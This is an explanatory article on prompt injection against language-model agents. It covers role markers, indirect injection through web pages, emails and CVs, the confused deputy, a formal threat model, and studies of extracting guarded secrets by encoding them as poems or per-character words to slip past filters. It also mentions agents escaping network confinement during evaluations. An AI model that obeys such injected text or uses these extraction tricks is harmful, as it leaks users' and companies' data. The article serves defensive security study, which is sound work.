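# Why a language model that holds secrets or runs arbitrary code lets an attacker who controls its input compromise the system

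## How an attacker's text reaches a language model

A large language model is a program that takes text and computes what text is likely to come next. Companies have built such models into products that answer customers, summarise email, search the web and write software, and many of these products feed the model text that strangers wrote. This makes prompt injection possible, an attack in which someone places text where the model will read it and causes the model to depart from what its developer or user asked. The harm depends on what the model can access. An attacker who takes over a translation service gets a bad translation, but one who takes over an assistant that holds a company's passwords or can run programs on the company's computers may get the passwords or take control of the computers.

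### One sequence of tokens

Language models work on tokens, short pieces of text such as a common word, a syllable or a punctuation mark, each with its own number. A harness, the ordinary software around the model, prepares the model's input, runs the actions it requests and enforces permissions. For every response, the harness joins the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents and search results into one text, called the context. Hugging Face's guide *Chat templates* explains that a chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", which the model continues to produce its reply.

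The harness separates messages with role markers, reserved tokens that open each message and label its source. OpenAI has published the format its gpt-oss models use, with a worked example. The example starts with a system message that gives the model's identity and the date, followed by a developer message that tells the model to be friendly and lists functions for looking up the weather. The user then asks about the weather in San Francisco, the model notes that it needs a weather function and calls one, and the function returns its answer (sunny, 20 degrees). The last tokens open a new assistant message, which the model then continues. The model receives all the text in the same form, as one sequence of numbers, whether it came from the developer, the user, the model itself or an outside data source.

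### What the role markers do

The markers have a large effect on how a model behaves. Hugging Face's guide compares two chat models that share a base model but use different markers. One has bracketed labels around the user's messages, and the other has separate tokens for user and assistant. Either model would perform drastically worse with the wrong markers. If the harness leaves out the marker that opens the reply, a model may continue the user's message instead of answering it. Both effects occur because the model was trained on many conversations in one format, so the markers shift what it is likely to write next.

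OpenAI ranks the gpt-oss roles in order of priority: system, developer, user, assistant and tool output. A web page that arrives through a tool should therefore rank below everything else. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, an account of the company's rules for model behaviour, describes a similar order as a chain of command, in which each instruction has an authority level that the model "is instructed to prioritize". The application, not the model, sets the role labels, as OpenAI (2024) specified in an early version of those rules, so the label on a message is normally correct. The weakness is that the model may not give the message the priority its label calls for.

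When a program asks an operating system for a file it may not open, the operating system refuses, however the request is worded. A language model has no equivalent check on how a tool message affects its next token. Training can strengthen the model's tendency to respect the rank of instructions. In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-5-Mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, on conflicts between instructions of different rank, and its average score across 16 benchmarks rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Even with this improvement, the model falls short of the reliability expected of an operating system, whose permission checks would be considered broken if they held only 94% of the time.

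Some evidence from models' internal activations supports the same conclusion. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's activations and estimates which role the model assigns to a piece of text. The training passages were identical except for their role markers, so the probe could learn only the markers' effect on the activations. The researchers then relabelled user messages from 200 real conversations as tool output. How the messages sounded outweighed the new label, so the probe still gave them a 76 to 88% probability of being user text, depending on the model, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output.

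The experiment covered four models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, so it did not test the largest ones. A probe reading also does not by itself show that a model disobeyed, but attacks succeeded more often when the probe measured a closer resemblance to user text. In 1,000 attempts by Ye and colleagues to make an agent send a file to an outsider, the success rate was 2% where the measured resemblance was lowest and 70% where it was highest.

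Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) point out in *Same Bytes, Different Authority* that a malicious tool result can imitate the role markers, because tool output enters the same token stream as they do.

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C wrote that current models enforce no security boundary between the instructions in a prompt and the data in it. He also wrote, more bluntly, that inside a model there is no distinction between data and instructions, and that "there is only ever 'next token'". Taken literally, this broader claim is a little too strong, because markers do leave a trace, without which Ye and colleagues could not have trained their probe.

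### How a model acts

By itself, a model can only produce text. To let it do more, a developer gives it tools, which are functions such as a database query, a web request or a shell (a program that runs typed commands). "The model never runs anything on its own," according to Anthropic's guide to its Claude models, *How tool use works*. The model writes a request, and other software carries it out.

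The harness first puts a description of each tool into the context, with its name and the inputs it takes. When a tool fits the task, the model writes a request in a fixed format. In the example in Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, the model names a weather function and gives a city and a unit of temperature. The harness extracts the name and inputs from this text and runs the function. It adds the result ("15 degrees") to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model, which either writes another request or finishes. An agent is a model that repeats this loop to carry out a task.

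The loop helps an attacker in two ways. First, the harness receives a tool's name and inputs, which look the same whether the model wrote them because of the user's question or because of a sentence on a hostile web page. A harness that runs every well-formed request will therefore run the attacker's too. Second, each round resends what came before, so hostile text in an early result stays in the context for the rest of the task unless the harness removes it.

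Anthropic runs its web search, web fetching and code execution tools on its own servers. A single request from a developer's application can trigger several searches before an answer comes back, so the application reads the results after the model has used them.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

The idea dates from September 2022, when developers were starting to build products on OpenAI's GPT-3 model by joining strings. A translation service, for example, combined a fixed line asking for a translation with whatever the customer typed after it. Riley Goodside showed that if the customer typed an instruction to ignore the line above and output a silly phrase, GPT-3 would output the phrase. He then added a warning to the fixed line that said the text might contain tricks and told the model not to follow them, but GPT-3 still output the phrase.

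The next day, the software developer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack and extended it with an input to the translation prompt that asked for a copy of the full prompt text. GPT-3 printed the developer's line in English, then translated Willison's request into Spanish. That line had no value, but Willison pointed out that future companies might treat a carefully written prompt as their main asset, and any customer could ask for it. Within days, people were attacking a recruitment company's Twitter bot the same way. One user got it to reveal its initial instructions, and another got it to threaten the president.

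Willison chose the name by analogy with SQL injection, an attack on databases. If a program builds a database command by pasting in what a user typed, the user can type part of a command and the database will run it. The fix is to send the command and the user's values separately, so that the database never interprets a value as a command. Willison hoped for a model interface with the same separation. One of OpenAI's models already took instruction and input as separate parameters, but the attack still worked through the input. By April 2023 he had added a note calling the separation "extremely difficult, if not impossible" with current model designs. David C regards the analogy as dangerous because it leads experienced security staff to expect the same kind of fix.

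In all these cases the attacker typed into the product directly, which is called direct prompt injection. The customer who extracts a translation prompt is attacking the developer, and gains little beyond what the developer put into the prompt. The threat changed once products began to fetch text on their own. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker with no access to the product plants instructions in material that the model will read for somebody else. The victim is now the user, who may have asked only what a web page is about.

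In David C's example, a recruiter uses a tool to screen CVs. The harness sends the model an instruction to score each CV against the job requirements, followed by the CVs. One candidate has hidden text in their CV that instructs the model to approve it for interview. The recruiter doesn't see this text, but the model receives it in the same sequence as the harness's instruction. The candidate can therefore give the model instructions without using the tool.

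Greshake and colleagues sorted the ways in which such text can arrive:

- Retrieval: the attacker publishes a page, a social media post or a code library and waits for a search or a coding assistant to fetch it. Ordinary search optimisation can push the page up the rankings.
- Delivery: the attacker sends an email to someone whose assistant or spam filter processes incoming mail.
- The user's own hands: the attacker's website adds text to a passage that the user copies and pastes into a chat.

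The text was easy to hide. Bing Chat, a search assistant built on GPT-4, could read the open page from a sidebar in Microsoft's Edge browser, and instructions invisible to a human visitor still affected it. A short first instruction could also direct the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The paper demonstrated attacks on Bing Chat, code-completion systems and its own test applications, but it did not measure how often they succeeded, and the models involved are long out of date. Its central comparison is less dated. The paper argued that when a model can call tools, processing untrusted text is close to running an untrusted program, because the text can determine which tools the model calls and with what inputs.

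People often confuse prompt injection with jailbreaking, which is the attempt to get past a model's safety training so that it produces content its maker has forbidden, such as instructions for making a drug. Early jailbreaks described an imaginary scenario in which the model had no restrictions. To separate the two terms, Willison (2024) defines prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins a developer's trusted text to somebody else's untrusted text, and he does not count an attack without that joining as prompt injection (his definitions are reproduced in maxime.sh's *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*). Usage is not settled, and Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as prompt injection when the user's message imitates a more privileged role. The distinction is still useful because the two attacks can harm different people. Someone who jailbreaks a chatbot gets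 forbidden text on their own screen and need not touch anyone else's data. Prompt injection can make a product harm its own user or owner even when every word the model writes looks harmless, since "send this file to that address" breaks no content rule.

### Where a secret can sit

Which secrets an attacker can take depends partly on where they are. A secret is any value whose disclosure gives access or causes harm, such as a password, a private record, or an access token (a string of characters that a program presents in place of a password). In a system built around a language model, a secret can be in one of three places.

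The first place a model can hold a secret is its context. A developer may write a key into the instructions, a user may paste in a medical letter, or a tool may return a customer's record along with the answer. Willison's translation line was also in the context. An attacker who can see the model's reply needs no tool to get a secret that is already there.

A secret can also sit in a file or a variable that a tool can read. Ye and colleagues gave their test agent a shell and a local file of the kind programmers use to store passwords and keys. The agent's task was to summarise a web page that contained a hidden request to send the file away. The file's contents were not in the context when the task began, and they need not enter it later, because a shell command can upload a file without displaying it. In that case, a filter that scans the model's replies for passwords would find nothing.

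The third place is a separate service to which the model can only send requests. According to Anthropic's guide, Claude receives the description of a developer's tool and the result it returns, but never the code behind it. A function that looks up orders can therefore keep the database password in its own code, and no injected sentence can make the model write out a password it has not received. The password can still leak, however. Error messages go back to the model as text, and a badly written one may include the password. A model that also has a shell on the same machine may be able to open the function's files, which moves the secret back to the second place. Even if the password stays hidden, the attacker can still get the model to request somebody else's orders, and the service will use the password to fetch them. Security engineers call this pattern the confused deputy.

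## The threat model and its premises

Security researchers generalise from cases like the order lookup to a threat model, which is a statement of what an attacker can do and what a defender may rely on. For language models it comes down to a short argument:

1. The attacker controls some of the text in the context.
2. Text in the context can steer the model's output.
3. The output can carry anything in the context and can call any tool the harness offers.
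4. The harness runs those calls with its own authority, not the attacker's.
5. So the attacker can gain whatever that authority covers and nothing beyond it, and the model's instructions do not move the limit.

A line in the developer's prompt that forbids the model to reveal customer records may well make an attack harder. It does not change the limit on what an attacker can do, because the harness still has the same capabilities.

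### Facts and assumptions

Premise 1 does not hold for a program that reads only what its owner typed, but it holds for most agents. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) lists what an outsider may be able to write: bug reports, documentation, build logs, package descriptions, retrieved documents, stored memories and messages from other agents. The attacker does not control the model's weights, the machine that hosts it or the user's own request. *Ghost in the Context* (2026) gives everyday cases, such as a customer who reaches a support agent by filing a ticket, without having to break into anything.

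Premise 2 has a weak version and a strong one. The weak version, that an attacker's input can affect what the agent does, follows from how models work. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent's next action as a random draw from a distribution that depends on the user's prompt, the record of earlier actions and results, and the agent's stored memory. A hostile web page that the agent has fetched is part of that record, so it can affect the draw. The strong version, that an attacker can push the distribution wherever they like, is a cautious assumption.

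Premise 3 is mostly a fact. A reply uses the same kind of tokens as the context, nothing in the model marks a password as text it can't repeat, and a tool call is also text. But a developer can make the premise false. For example, if the harness accepts only one of five labels for each ticket and discards any other output, an attacker can still get a ticket mislabelled but can extract at most a little over two bits of information per ticket.

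Premise 4 describes the default behavior of common software. In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. All three let a developer choose which tools the model can call, but by default none checks whether the user is allowed to make a particular call with a given account number or amount. In a test, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed model output that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account, and LangChain applied the change to a mock payment system. The audit covered only public code, and developers can add the missing check, so the finding applies to the toolkits' defaults and not to every agent.

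Nearly all the pessimism in the argument therefore lies in the strong version of premise 2.

### The formal statement

Let s stand for the secrets in the context, x for the attacker's text, and c for everything else, including the developer's instructions and the user's request. The model's output is then M(c, s, x). With c and x fixed, the output depends on s alone, so every text an attacker might write picks out one function of the secrets. A polite question about a late parcel picks out a dull function, whose value is the same whatever the password is. The threat model assumes that the attacker can have any function at all:

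> For every function f there is a text x such that M(c, s, x) = f(s).

The assumption concerns functions because the attacker writes the text without knowing the password s, so the text has to work for any password. If f(s) = s, the model prints the password. If f spells the password backwards, a filter that searches replies for the password will miss it. If f ignores s and always returns a request to delete an order, the attacker does damage without learning anything. f may also return a program for a tool to run, with the password inserted where the program needs it.

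Now let E(y) be everything the harness does when the model outputs y, and let H measure the harm. For any model,

> the maximum over x of H(E(M(c, s, x))) ≤ the maximum over f of H(E(f(s))).

The left side is the worst that any attack text can do with this model, and the right side is the worst that any output could do. The inequality needs no assumption about the model, because each attack text corresponds to one of the functions on the right. Under the assumption, the two sides are equal. Neither c nor M appears on the right, so firmer instructions or a better model don't change that side. To lower it, a developer has to remove secrets from s or actions from E, which is premise 5.

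With an agent, s can also grow, because the result of a tool call joins the context. A file that the model could only request in one round becomes text it can repeat in the next. If the file holds a key to another service, the model can use the key to access that service in the round after that. To find the attacker's full reach, a designer has to follow this chain until no step gives access to anything new.

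Read literally, the assumption is false. A context has a maximum length, so there are far fewer attack texts than functions. Models usually sample their output, so a text may work on one try and fail on the next, and no text will get a model to break a strong cipher in a single reply. Even when a suitable text exists, the formula doesn't guarantee that anyone will find it. These limits protect a system less than they might seem to, because an attacker needs only simple functions, such as copying a string or inserting it into a request, which models perform routinely.

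### Why designers assume the worst

"The model relays whatever it sees" is thus a worst-case assumption for designing systems, and it is a poor prediction of how any one attack will go. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test in which 27 models attempted the attacker's action at rates from 0 to 100%, and OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) says that most of the attacks on ChatGPT that the company knows of fail because the model refuses.

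*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats the model as untrusted, so its proposed defences must work however the model behaves, even if an attacker can easily manipulate it. Operating systems treat programs the same way, with protections designed to hold even if a program is malicious. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) makes a narrower assumption. It trusts the model at the start but assumes that an attacker may compromise it while it reads a tool's output.

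OpenAI compares the model to human staff. A company that lets support workers grant refunds expects some customers to lie or make threats and some workers to give in, so its software caps the refund. The cap works without anyone measuring how gullible the workers are.

An attacker can also keep trying new attacks, while an average success rate measures only how a system fares against the attacks in a test. Willison (2023), in *Prompt injection*, wrote that plenty of defences are 95% effective, and that attackers will find the other 5% and probably share it.

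Two papers claim mathematical support for some of this pessimism. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) claims to prove that perfect prevention is impossible in a model that represents instructions and data the same way and enforces no separation between them. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) concludes that if a wrapper, which alters prompts before the model receives them, is continuous and leaves safe prompts alone, it must also let at least one borderline prompt through unchanged. Even if both results hold, they show only that some failure exists, which is much weaker than showing that an attacker can make the model compute any function they want. *The Defense Trilemma* also has to treat prompts as points in a continuous space, which it does by interpolating between real prompts, and the points in between may not correspond to any text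 a person could send.

Applied in full, the worst-case assumption counts against any assistant that both reads strangers' email and sends email unsupervised, even though many people want an assistant to do both. The assumption also protects a system only to the extent that its designer knows E, the list of what the harness can do. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* discusses the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI's agents, with no outside attacker, broke into Hugging Face's systems during internal evaluations. Network restrictions were supposed to confine the agents, but a shared service that supplied software packages could make outside requests for them. The agents' real authority therefore included whatever that service would fetch.

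### Hardy's compiler

The confused deputy is older than language models. Norm Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he called a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, in a directory named SYSX. A user who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on which programming language features people used and wrote them to STAT, a file in SYSX. Tymshare therefore gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write any file in SYSX.

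The billing records were also in SYSX, in a file named BILL. A user who had learned the name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had the licence, the operating system let it open BILL, and the debugging output replaced the billing information.

Hardy considered the obvious repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write to other directories, but users had good reasons to send output there. It could refuse the name SYSX, but that name didn't exist when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access might want to write to SYSX. It could refuse BILL, but other files were sensitive too. The code was correct until Tymshare added the licence.

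Hardy argued that the compiler had authority from two sources, the user and the licence, and could not specify which to use for each file. Tymshare added a system call that let a program choose between the two, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and a user with no rights over BILL would have no capability for it to give.

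The parts of the story correspond to parts of an agent:

| At Tymshare | In an agent |
|---|---|
| The compiler | The model and its harness |
| The user who named the file | Whoever wrote the hostile text in the context |
| The file name the user typed | The inputs that the hostile text puts into a tool call |
| The home files licence | The harness's passwords, access tokens and file permissions |
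| STAT, the file the licence was for | The records the agent needs for its task |
| BILL | Everything else that the same authority opens |
| The operating system, which checked the licence and allowed the write | The database, which checks the password and answers the query |

The differences mostly favour the agent's attacker. Hardy's user could choose only the target of one fixed operation, but an attacker who gets text into an agent's context can choose the operation too. Hardy's user also had to run the compiler, while an attacker can hide an instruction in a web page without having access to the agent.

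Researchers define "confused deputy attack" differently. For Siu and colleagues, it occurs when an agent uses its own permission to access a resource for a logged-in user who lacks that permission, such as an employee who asks for everybody's salaries. They classify instructions from a web page or an email separately, as indirect prompt injection. *Kairos* (2026) and *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) also apply the term to injected content, and the latter summarizes the idea this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended."

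Quarkslab, a security company, built a small medical assistant to demonstrate the problem. The assistant had a tool that returned the history of any patient whose number it received. A logged-in patient asked for another patient's history and got it. Quarkslab then added a line to the developer's instructions that restricted the model to the current patient's records, and the same request failed. An instruction hidden in a web page about a diabetes study still extracted the other patient's records. The attack stopped working once the tool itself checked that the requested number matched the logged-in patient's. Quarkslab used Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and reported no success rates, so the demonstration is weak evidence of how easily the attack would work on a current model. It does illustrate premise 5, because the new instruction changed which attacks succeeded, but the records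 remained accessible until the tool changed.

### Why the remedy for SQL injection does not carry over

Parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. The database determines what the command means before it handles the user's values, so it treats any SQL typed into a name field as part of the name. David C points out that defences against related flaws also work by enforcing separation. Some ARM processors, for instance, tag memory by purpose and enforce the tags.

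A language model computes each token of its output from the whole context, so the command is never settled before the data arrives. According to David C, markers and training try to impose a distinction between commands and data on a technology that doesn't have one.

A better architecture might supply the distinction, but another difficulty would remain. People often use a model because they want the text it reads to change what it does, whereas a customer's name should never change what a database command does. Siu and colleagues give the example of a user who asks a cooking agent to follow a recipe from a website. The agent should follow the instruction to bake at 350°F, even though the website is untrusted, but ignore an instruction to email all the user's data. Both instructions have the same form and can come from the same page, and no marker in the text shows which one serves the user's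 request.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that hostile data can also do harm without containing any instructions, by corrupting the inputs of a tool call. For example, a fake invoice that lists the wrong bank account could cause an agent that pays bills to send money to that account.

Parameterised queries between the model and the database don't help either. If an injected sentence makes the model request another customer's order, the database receives a valid command with a valid order number and returns the order.

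David C therefore thinks developers should treat prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than as code injection. He argues that developers can repair a classical confused deputy but cannot make a model unconfusable, and that prompt injection may never have a complete fix like the one for SQL injection. He puts the impact at the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools, which is close to premise 5. He adds that a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

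His pessimism applies to the model, but not to every system built around one. In Quarkslab's demonstration, the model remained just as easy to confuse, but the tool stopped relying on it to decide whose records to fetch.

### What one malicious ticket can reach

The following example is invented. A company that sells kitchen appliances has an assistant that reads customers' tickets and replies to them. The developer has put a database password into the assistant's instructions, so that the model can write Python programs to look up orders. The password opens 40,000 customer records. The Python runs on the company's server, with access to the internet and no special restrictions. One customer, entitled to see one record, sends a ticket with instructions for the model. On the worst-case assumption, that ticket can reach:

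- **The password.** It is in the context, so the model can include it in the reply, and the attacker needs no Python. If the database accepts connections from outside, the attacker can then log in directly, and can keep doing so after the company closes the ticket, until somebody changes the password.
- **All 40,000 records.** A Python program can log in with the password, read the records and send them to the attacker's server. The records need not appear in the reply or in the context.
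- **The contents of the database.** If the password also allows changes, the ticket can redirect deliveries or delete orders.
- **Whatever else the Python process can open.** This includes files on the server, any other passwords stored where the process can read them, and other machines that accept its connections.
- **Later tickets.** If the process can write to files or notes that the assistant will read again, the attacker's text can affect replies to other customers. *Kairos* counts this kind of persistence among the attacker's goals.

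Each item on the list comes from something the assistant holds or can run. If the developer adds a rule against disclosing the password and the model nearly always obeys it, the attacker will need more attempts or a better text, but the list stays the same. Removing the password from the context or blocking the Python code from reaching the database would shorten the list.

What the attacker can reach is also limited. Suppose the company's payroll system has its own password, which is not on this server, and sits on a network that the server cannot reach. Then no wording of the ticket will give the attacker access to it. The company can establish this by checking its passwords and network connections, without predicting how the model will respond.

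### Two cases at the boundary

If the company removes the password, the ability to run Python and everything else confidential, and keeps only a model that answers whoever writes to it, then by the argument above an attacker should gain almost nothing. Willison reached the same view about his translation program, which he had tricked into talking like a pirate. He wrote that if a program shows its output only to the person who sent the text, tricking it is not a crisis. The sender may extract the developer's prompt, but he advises developers to treat prompts as public anyway. The severity of such a leak depends on what the prompt contains, and Microsoft rates it by the sensitivity of the extracted text.

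A model's output can harm people who rely on it even when an attacker gains no access to data or actions. Mark Riedl added white text to his white academic web page asking Bing to mention that he was an expert on time travel, and Bing's answers about him began to do so. This was not a system compromise, and *Kairos* excludes harm from response text alone from its threat model. Anyone who relied on Bing's answer would still have been misled, as would a hiring manager who trusts a model's score for a doctored CV. Limiting only the harness's authority does not protect them.

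The other case is a user who attacks an assistant that holds only that user's own data. Even a completely successful attack gives the user only data they could already open. Microsoft's reward programme for flaws in its Copilot assistant normally pays nothing for prompt injections with no security impact on anyone but the attacker. Microsoft's severity ratings for AI systems (Microsoft, 2023) also usually place a flaw out of scope when it affects only the attacker. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses the term only for text from a third party, so this user's attack would not count as a prompt injection under its definition.

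The case is harmless only while the assistant holds nothing that belongs to anyone else. If the developer leaves a company access token in the context, the user can gain something by extracting it. The case can also become harmful when the assistant reads text from a stranger. Willison described an assistant that could search its owner's email and send replies, and asked what it would do with a message telling it to forward the three most interesting recent emails to an outside address and then delete them. The owner gains nothing by tricking the assistant into revealing mail they can already read, but the stranger who sent the message could obtain that mail.

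## Why a secret in the context cannot be relied on to stay there

A developer who puts a secret in the context usually tells the model to keep it private. Suppose a company's assistant is given the four-digit code 7342 and told never to reveal it. The model may still write 7342 in a reply, or it may write the code in another form, such as the digits backwards or a poem whose lines have seven, three, four and two words. The code may also influence an answer that seems unrelated to it. If a customer asks for a list of random four-digit numbers and the model avoids 7342, the list carries information about the code without containing it.

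A simple search of the reply will find a secret code that the model states outright. If the model transforms the code, finding it takes a reader who knows or guesses the transformation. The code can also influence replies in ways that may show up only in statistics over many of them.

### Non-interference

Computer security has a strict definition of a secret that stays where it is, called non-interference. The classical test, which *AgentSecBench* (2026) adapts to agents, is whether changing a protected input can change anything an outsider observes. Language models choose their words partly at random, so *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for describing agents, states its guarantee in terms of probabilities. In the notation of the threat model, M(c, s, x) is the model's output, s the secret, x the attacker's text and c everything else in the context. Non-interference then requires:

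> For every c and x, and for any two secrets s and s′, M(c, s, x) and M(c, s′, x) have the same probability distribution.

If this holds, an attacker who reads a million replies knows no more about the code than before the first one.

An instruction not to reveal the secret does not provide this guarantee. The instruction is part of c, and it changes how likely each reply is, but it does not make those probabilities the same for every secret. Obeying the instruction can itself violate non-interference. Suppose the secret is a single digit, and when someone asks for random digits, the model never writes the secret digit but picks evenly among the other nine. In a list of 100 digits, the chance that any of the other nine is missing is less than one in 10,000, so the missing digit is almost certainly the secret. To satisfy non-interference, the model would have to write the secret digit as often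 as it would if the secret were something else, which the instruction forbids.

A designer also cannot simply require non-interference from an agent. *GIF* (Štorek, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) describes this requirement as too strong, because any token in the context may slightly affect any later token. According to *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025), enforcing it would prevent an agent that had read private data from calling any tool whose effects outsiders might see. That paper adopts a weaker property, explicit secrecy, which stops an agent from passing private data directly to outsiders but lets an observer learn something from the agent's choices. For example, an agent that reads a medical letter and then searches for cancer specialists reveals something about the letter without copying any of its text.

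### Counting bits

When non-interference fails, the amount of information that leaks about the secret matters. Information theory measures this amount in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes/no question when both answers are equally likely. The mutual information between a secret and an output is the number of bits by which the output reduces an observer's uncertainty about the secret. It is zero exactly when the secret and the output are independent.

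A random N-digit number has 10^N possible values, so it holds

> log₂(10^N) = N × log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32N bits.

A four-digit code therefore holds 13.3 bits, and a nine-digit number holds 29.9. Cryptographic keys often have 128 random bits, about as many as a 39-digit number holds.

A reliable yes/no answer gives the attacker at most one bit of information. A series of k such answers has at most 2^k outcomes, and the attacker needs a different outcome for each possible secret, so a four-digit code takes at least 14 answers and a 128-bit key at least 128. An answer that is wrong 40% of the time gives at most about 0.03 bits, which raises the number needed for the key to roughly 4,400. Against the harness that accepts only five labels, an attacker would need at least 56 tickets to extract the key.

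These minimums protect a secret only where the output is that narrow. A model that writes free text can state all 128 bits of the key in one line. The attacker may not need every bit, since each one halves the number of candidates. An attacker with 100 bits has about 268 million candidates left, which a computer can quickly try if it has a way to check them.

### Early tests of guarded secrets

The first large tests covered secrets that attackers could read in a reply or work out from it. *Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2024) describes an online game in which a language model guarded each player's simulated bank account. The player chose an access code and wrote text to go before and after whatever a visitor typed. The model was supposed to answer "access granted" only to someone who entered the code. Other players, who could not see the code or the surrounding text, tried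 to get in. The game collected 563,349 attacks and 118,377 defences.

Some attackers made the model grant access without the access code. Others extracted the code, which players had often written into the defence itself. Toyer and colleagues detected extractions by checking whether the code appeared in the reply and whether the attacker entered the right code immediately afterwards. The second check catches replies that only hint at the code. Successful strategies included asking for a poem or a piece of software that contained the access code. Llama 2 models sometimes gave away parts of the defence while explaining why they refused an attack.

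The models date from 2023, and the benchmark that Toyer and colleagues built from the game keeps only attacks that had already worked on at least two of three models, so its failure rates don't describe ordinary use. But players found many ways to get a code that only a prompt protected, and Toyer and colleagues concluded that prompting is not a sufficient safeguard.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that gave defenders more tools. The secret was a random six-character string in the prompt of GPT-3.5 or Llama 2. Each defence could combine instructions with two filters on the model's replies, one a short program and the other a language model. The organisers rejected defences that made the model useless for other tasks and accepted 44 of the 72 submitted. In 137,063 chats, attackers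 broke all 44 at least once.

Only 4% of those chats succeeded. Every defence was eventually defeated despite this low rate, because attackers could practise on each one as often as they liked before the scored round. The best defenders planted decoy secrets and deleted the real secret and common encodings of it from replies. The best attackers worked out which secrets were decoys. They then had the model describe the real one character by character, or represent each character by a repeated word, which the filters did not recognise.

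In *Whispers in the Machine*, Evertz, Chlosta and colleagues (2024) tested each attack separately in a "secret-key game". They put a random four-digit key in the model's instructions, told the model to protect it, and allowed the attacker a single message. They tried 14 kinds of attack, 100 times each, on two sizes of Llama 3.1, then repeated the tests with five defences, including tags around the user's text and a classifier for hostile prompts.

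| Share of attempts that revealed the key | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Llama 3.1, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary questions | 0% | 0% |
| Average of 14 attacks | 14.64% | 22.36% |
| Average with defences | 8.46% | 12.53% |
| Most successful attack | 91% | 82% |
| Most successful attack with defences | 39.6% | 36.8% |

Average success rates understate the danger because an attacker can choose the attack that works best. The defences helped overall, but not against every attack. The attack that succeeded 39.6% of the time on the smaller model with defences had failed in all 100 attempts without them.

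Evertz and colleagues also tested whether telling a model not to share confidential data stops it from leaking a secret. They connected the models to an email account and a file store, and asked them to summarise an email containing an attacker's hidden request for a secret key stored in the files. Both models emailed the key to the attacker in 99% of trials. The instruction cut this to 34% for the smaller model and 21% for the larger. When the attacker changed the email to get round the instruction, the rates rose to 97% and 94%.

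In the secret-key game, ordinary questions never revealed the key. But the researchers counted a reply as a leak only if it contained the key or described it closely enough for someone to guess it, so the test could not detect whether the key influenced the replies in other ways.

### Secrets that shape unrelated answers

Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, tested whether a secret word influences the stories a model writes. They gave each of seven models a secret word, told it not to mention the word or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A model then read two stories and picked the one whose writer had been given a particular word, so guessing would be right half the time. No story contained its secret word, but the reading model picked correctly 79% of the time for Meta's Llama 4 and 78% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When the word was "lighthouse", Opus wrote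 about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

The researchers then told the models to avoid any theme connected with the word. For Opus, the reader's accuracy fell to 25%, which is worse than guessing. This still leaks information, because an attacker who knows about the pattern can reverse the answer. Under the same instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper Anthropic model, set at least ten of its 15 stories in a lighthouse regardless of the word, except that it wrote about a hospital waiting room when the word was "lighthouse".

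Short jokes did not leak the secret word, partly because some models told the same stock joke for most of the words. The secrets were also single words with obvious associations, whereas a random password has no theme for a model to work into a story or avoid.

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested numbers, which are closer to a PIN. They gave eight commercial models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI a random number and told them never to reveal it. As a check, they asked for the number outright, in five ways and with four secrets per model, and the models refused all 160 requests. Those secrets had only one or two digits, so the check does not cover direct requests for longer ones.

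The main experiment used harmless requests, such as for lists of random numbers, invented tables, recipes and quizzes. An attacker can send the same requests to the public version of a model with secrets of their own choosing, and collect many answers whose secret is known. Fairoze and colleagues did this and used the answers to train a decoder, a small language model that predicts the secret from the answers. They then ran it on answers that the models had written while holding secrets that the decoder was not given. Its only input was the text that any customer would receive.

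| Digits in the secret | Bits | Best results from harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | Every secret recovered from six of the eight models |
| 2 | 6.6 | 100% exact recovery from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 4 | 13.3 | 82% exact recovery from Claude Opus 4.6, 44% from Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| 8 | 26.6 | 41% of single digits correct for Gemini 3.1 Pro, against 10% by chance |

Each figure is the best result from any combination of request, number of queries and decoder, so a typical attempt would do worse. Memorisation does not explain the results for longer secrets, because almost none of the four-digit test values and none of the eight-digit ones had appeared in the main training data.

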